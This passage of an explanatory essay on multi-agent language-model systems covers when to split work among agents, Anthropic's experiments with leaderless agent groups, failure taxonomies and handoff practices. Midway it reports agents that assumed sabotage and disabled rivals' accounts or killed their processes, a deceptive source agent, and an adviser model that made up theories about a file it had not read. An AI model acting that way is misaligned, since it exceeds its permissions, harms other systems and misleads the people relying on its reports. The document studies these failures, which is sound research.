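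*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one customer had about a dozen specialist agents behind a single chat service and found it hard to give users a consistent experience. Another customer measured roughly twice the speed with a single agent. Cornelißen also lists the problems that Anthropic sees in large organisations: details are lost in handoffs, departments build agents with overlapping duties, and each department tests its own part while nobody measures the whole result. This last problem was identified in team decision theory in the 1960s.

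Shopping is a task that is hard to divide among agents. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's guidance for online shops, explains that a request to return an item may involve the order history, the current basket and the catalogue at once. Separate agents must either fetch the same records repeatedly or pass the customer back and forth. The guidance reserves separate agents for self-contained jobs that fill up a context window, such as reading many documents to reach one short conclusion. It also makes an exception for an existing specialist system with strict compliance rules, which should take over the whole conversation.

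Sierra, a company that builds agents for businesses, has made a similar move to Anthropic's. It had separate internal agents for customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales. According to 虎嗅网's *猛蹬了几万行代码之后，我发现多角色Agent 和超长任务可能是两大坑* (2026), it merged them because employees had to decide which agent to ask and because tasks that crossed departments lost their context. *Building an internal agent* describes a similar experience on a smaller scale. The engineer often thought he needed workers and each time found an alternative that felt more natural, although he eventually used them.

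None of these reports isolates the effect of the number of agents. A company that replaces a team of agents usually also rewrites the prompts, removes redundant tools and applies what it learned the first time. A newer model may also work without the structure its predecessor needed. Rebuilding the team with equal care would probably have produced some of the same improvement.

Anthropic still recommends workers when a long context measurably harms a single agent, when several jobs can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. @IT's *「Claude Codeでトークン浪費」の原因 Anthropicが明かす「サブエージェント」5つの使い所と止め所* (2026) reports that, for its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic suggests considering delegation if a task means exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. If each step needs the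 complete output of the previous one, the work should stay in one session. These rules agree well with the experiments, where teams did best on web research with independent parts and worst on tasks that needed exact details from an earlier step.

### Agents without a clear leader

Most systems in use have a lead agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with agents that work as equals. These experiments use recent models but are closer to laboratory tests than to products.

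In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and coordinated through a shared forum. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated group found about three times as many flaws per million tokens, but roughly half of those flaws were outside the core code to which the independent agents had been restricted. Within the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. Much of the advantage therefore came from letting agents choose where to look, which is also possible for agents that don't communicate.

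Coordination was much harder when the agents had to build something together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game in one shared codebase. They submitted their changes as *pull requests*, proposals that must be merged into the main version. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests but merged few of them, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. All the games were bad, whether or not the researchers assigned roles or appointed a chief executive.

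The counts in these results support Yan's warning about parallel writers, and they suggest that the problem depends on the model. The results also fit the evidence on correlated errors. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents all start with the same idea, the group explores fewer possibilities than its size suggests.

Anthropic also repeated the hidden-profile test with newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in 400 trials per model. With most models, the groups picked the right option 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%. Discussion among current agents can thus recover most of the divided evidence, but so far this seems true only of the strongest model tested.

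Simply telling agents to take lone dissenters more seriously may not close the rest of the gap, because this helps when one agent has the decisive fact but does harm when one agent is deceptive. In another test, one of four sources sometimes lied, and agents that trusted every report made worse decisions.

The most extreme conflict arose because agents weren't told about each other's instructions. Three agents each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed or were following instructions too. They tended to assume sabotage, and some disabled their rivals' accounts or wrote software that kept killing the rivals' processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

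Cemri, Pan and colleagues had earlier tried to classify such breakdowns in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They studied transcripts from open-source frameworks such as MetaGPT and ChatDev and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group concerns the design of the system and includes agents that ignore their role or lose the conversation history. The second covers failures between agents, such as withholding information, ignoring what another agent has told them, or not asking when something is unclear. The third concerns checking, as when a team stops too early or approves a wrong result.

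Only some of these failures are losses of information in a handoff. A single agent can also stop too early or misread its instructions, so a list of failures in teams doesn't show how many came from splitting the task. The newer reports mostly concern the second group. Withheld facts explain many of the errors in hidden-profile tests, and Yan describes the same failure in a commercial product, where workers keep discoveries to themselves. The results for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 suggest that better models can reduce these failures, but not that every stronger model does.

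### How builders arrange handoffs

Builders use several methods to limit these losses, the first of which is to give each agent a detailed brief. Anthropic's research system originally sent out instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent now gives each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

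Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces a brief that a coding agent wrote for its worker. The brief lists four kinds of code to find, the folders to check and the keywords to try. Giving the worker the question before it summarises reduces the loss of relevant information. But briefs can be too detailed. Cognition's manager agents tended to prescribe how to do the work even when they knew little about the code, so it seems better to specify the question and leave the method to the worker.

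Shared files reduce the information lost when agents summarise each other's summaries. In Anthropic's research system, workers can save their full results outside the conversation and send the lead agent only a reference, so a later agent can open the original. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend the same practice and warn that source links, qualifications and open questions disappear first when one model summarises another's report. The slides don't include a measurement, but hedges also disappeared quickly in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of news summaries.

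A shared file can also hold decisions. Opus's lead agent wrote a document setting out how the parts of an application should fit together, so each builder knew what the others would assume. This addresses Yan's problem of conflicting choices, which sharing the evidence alone doesn't solve.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a worker in Claude Code reads in its own context and returns only a summary. This keeps the main agent's context short, but the summary doesn't show what the worker left out. If the worker includes a file path or web address for each claim, the main agent can go back to the source when it doubts the summary and find omitted details.

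The receiver can reduce the same kind of loss later by asking the sender questions once it discovers what it needs. In Cognition's design with a more capable adviser, the adviser sometimes received a question about a file that the first model had never opened. By default, it tended to make up a theory. Cognition now wants it to tell the first model to read the file and ask again. Anthropic's research system allowed less of this in 2025, because the lead agent had to wait for a whole set of workers to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked. It could only send out another set afterward.

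Unlike the other four, an isolated reviewer improves the result by receiving less information. Cognition found that its reviewing agent worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code. Even on code that Devin had written, the reviewer found an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. According to Yan, isolation helps because the coding agent has accumulated hours of instructions, files and failed attempts, while the reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. The reviewer may also question an instruction that the coding agent obeyed, such as a user's request for an insecure design.

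The reviewer mainly reduces the shortfall from context degradation, since the bugs were already there for the first agent to find. Yan doesn't compare the reviewer with the first agent rereading its own work after clearing its context, which might do as well. A reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions will also raise some objections that the user has already settled, so the first agent has to decide which ones to act on. Yan warns that without this step, the two agents can get stuck in a loop or start doing work that nobody requested.
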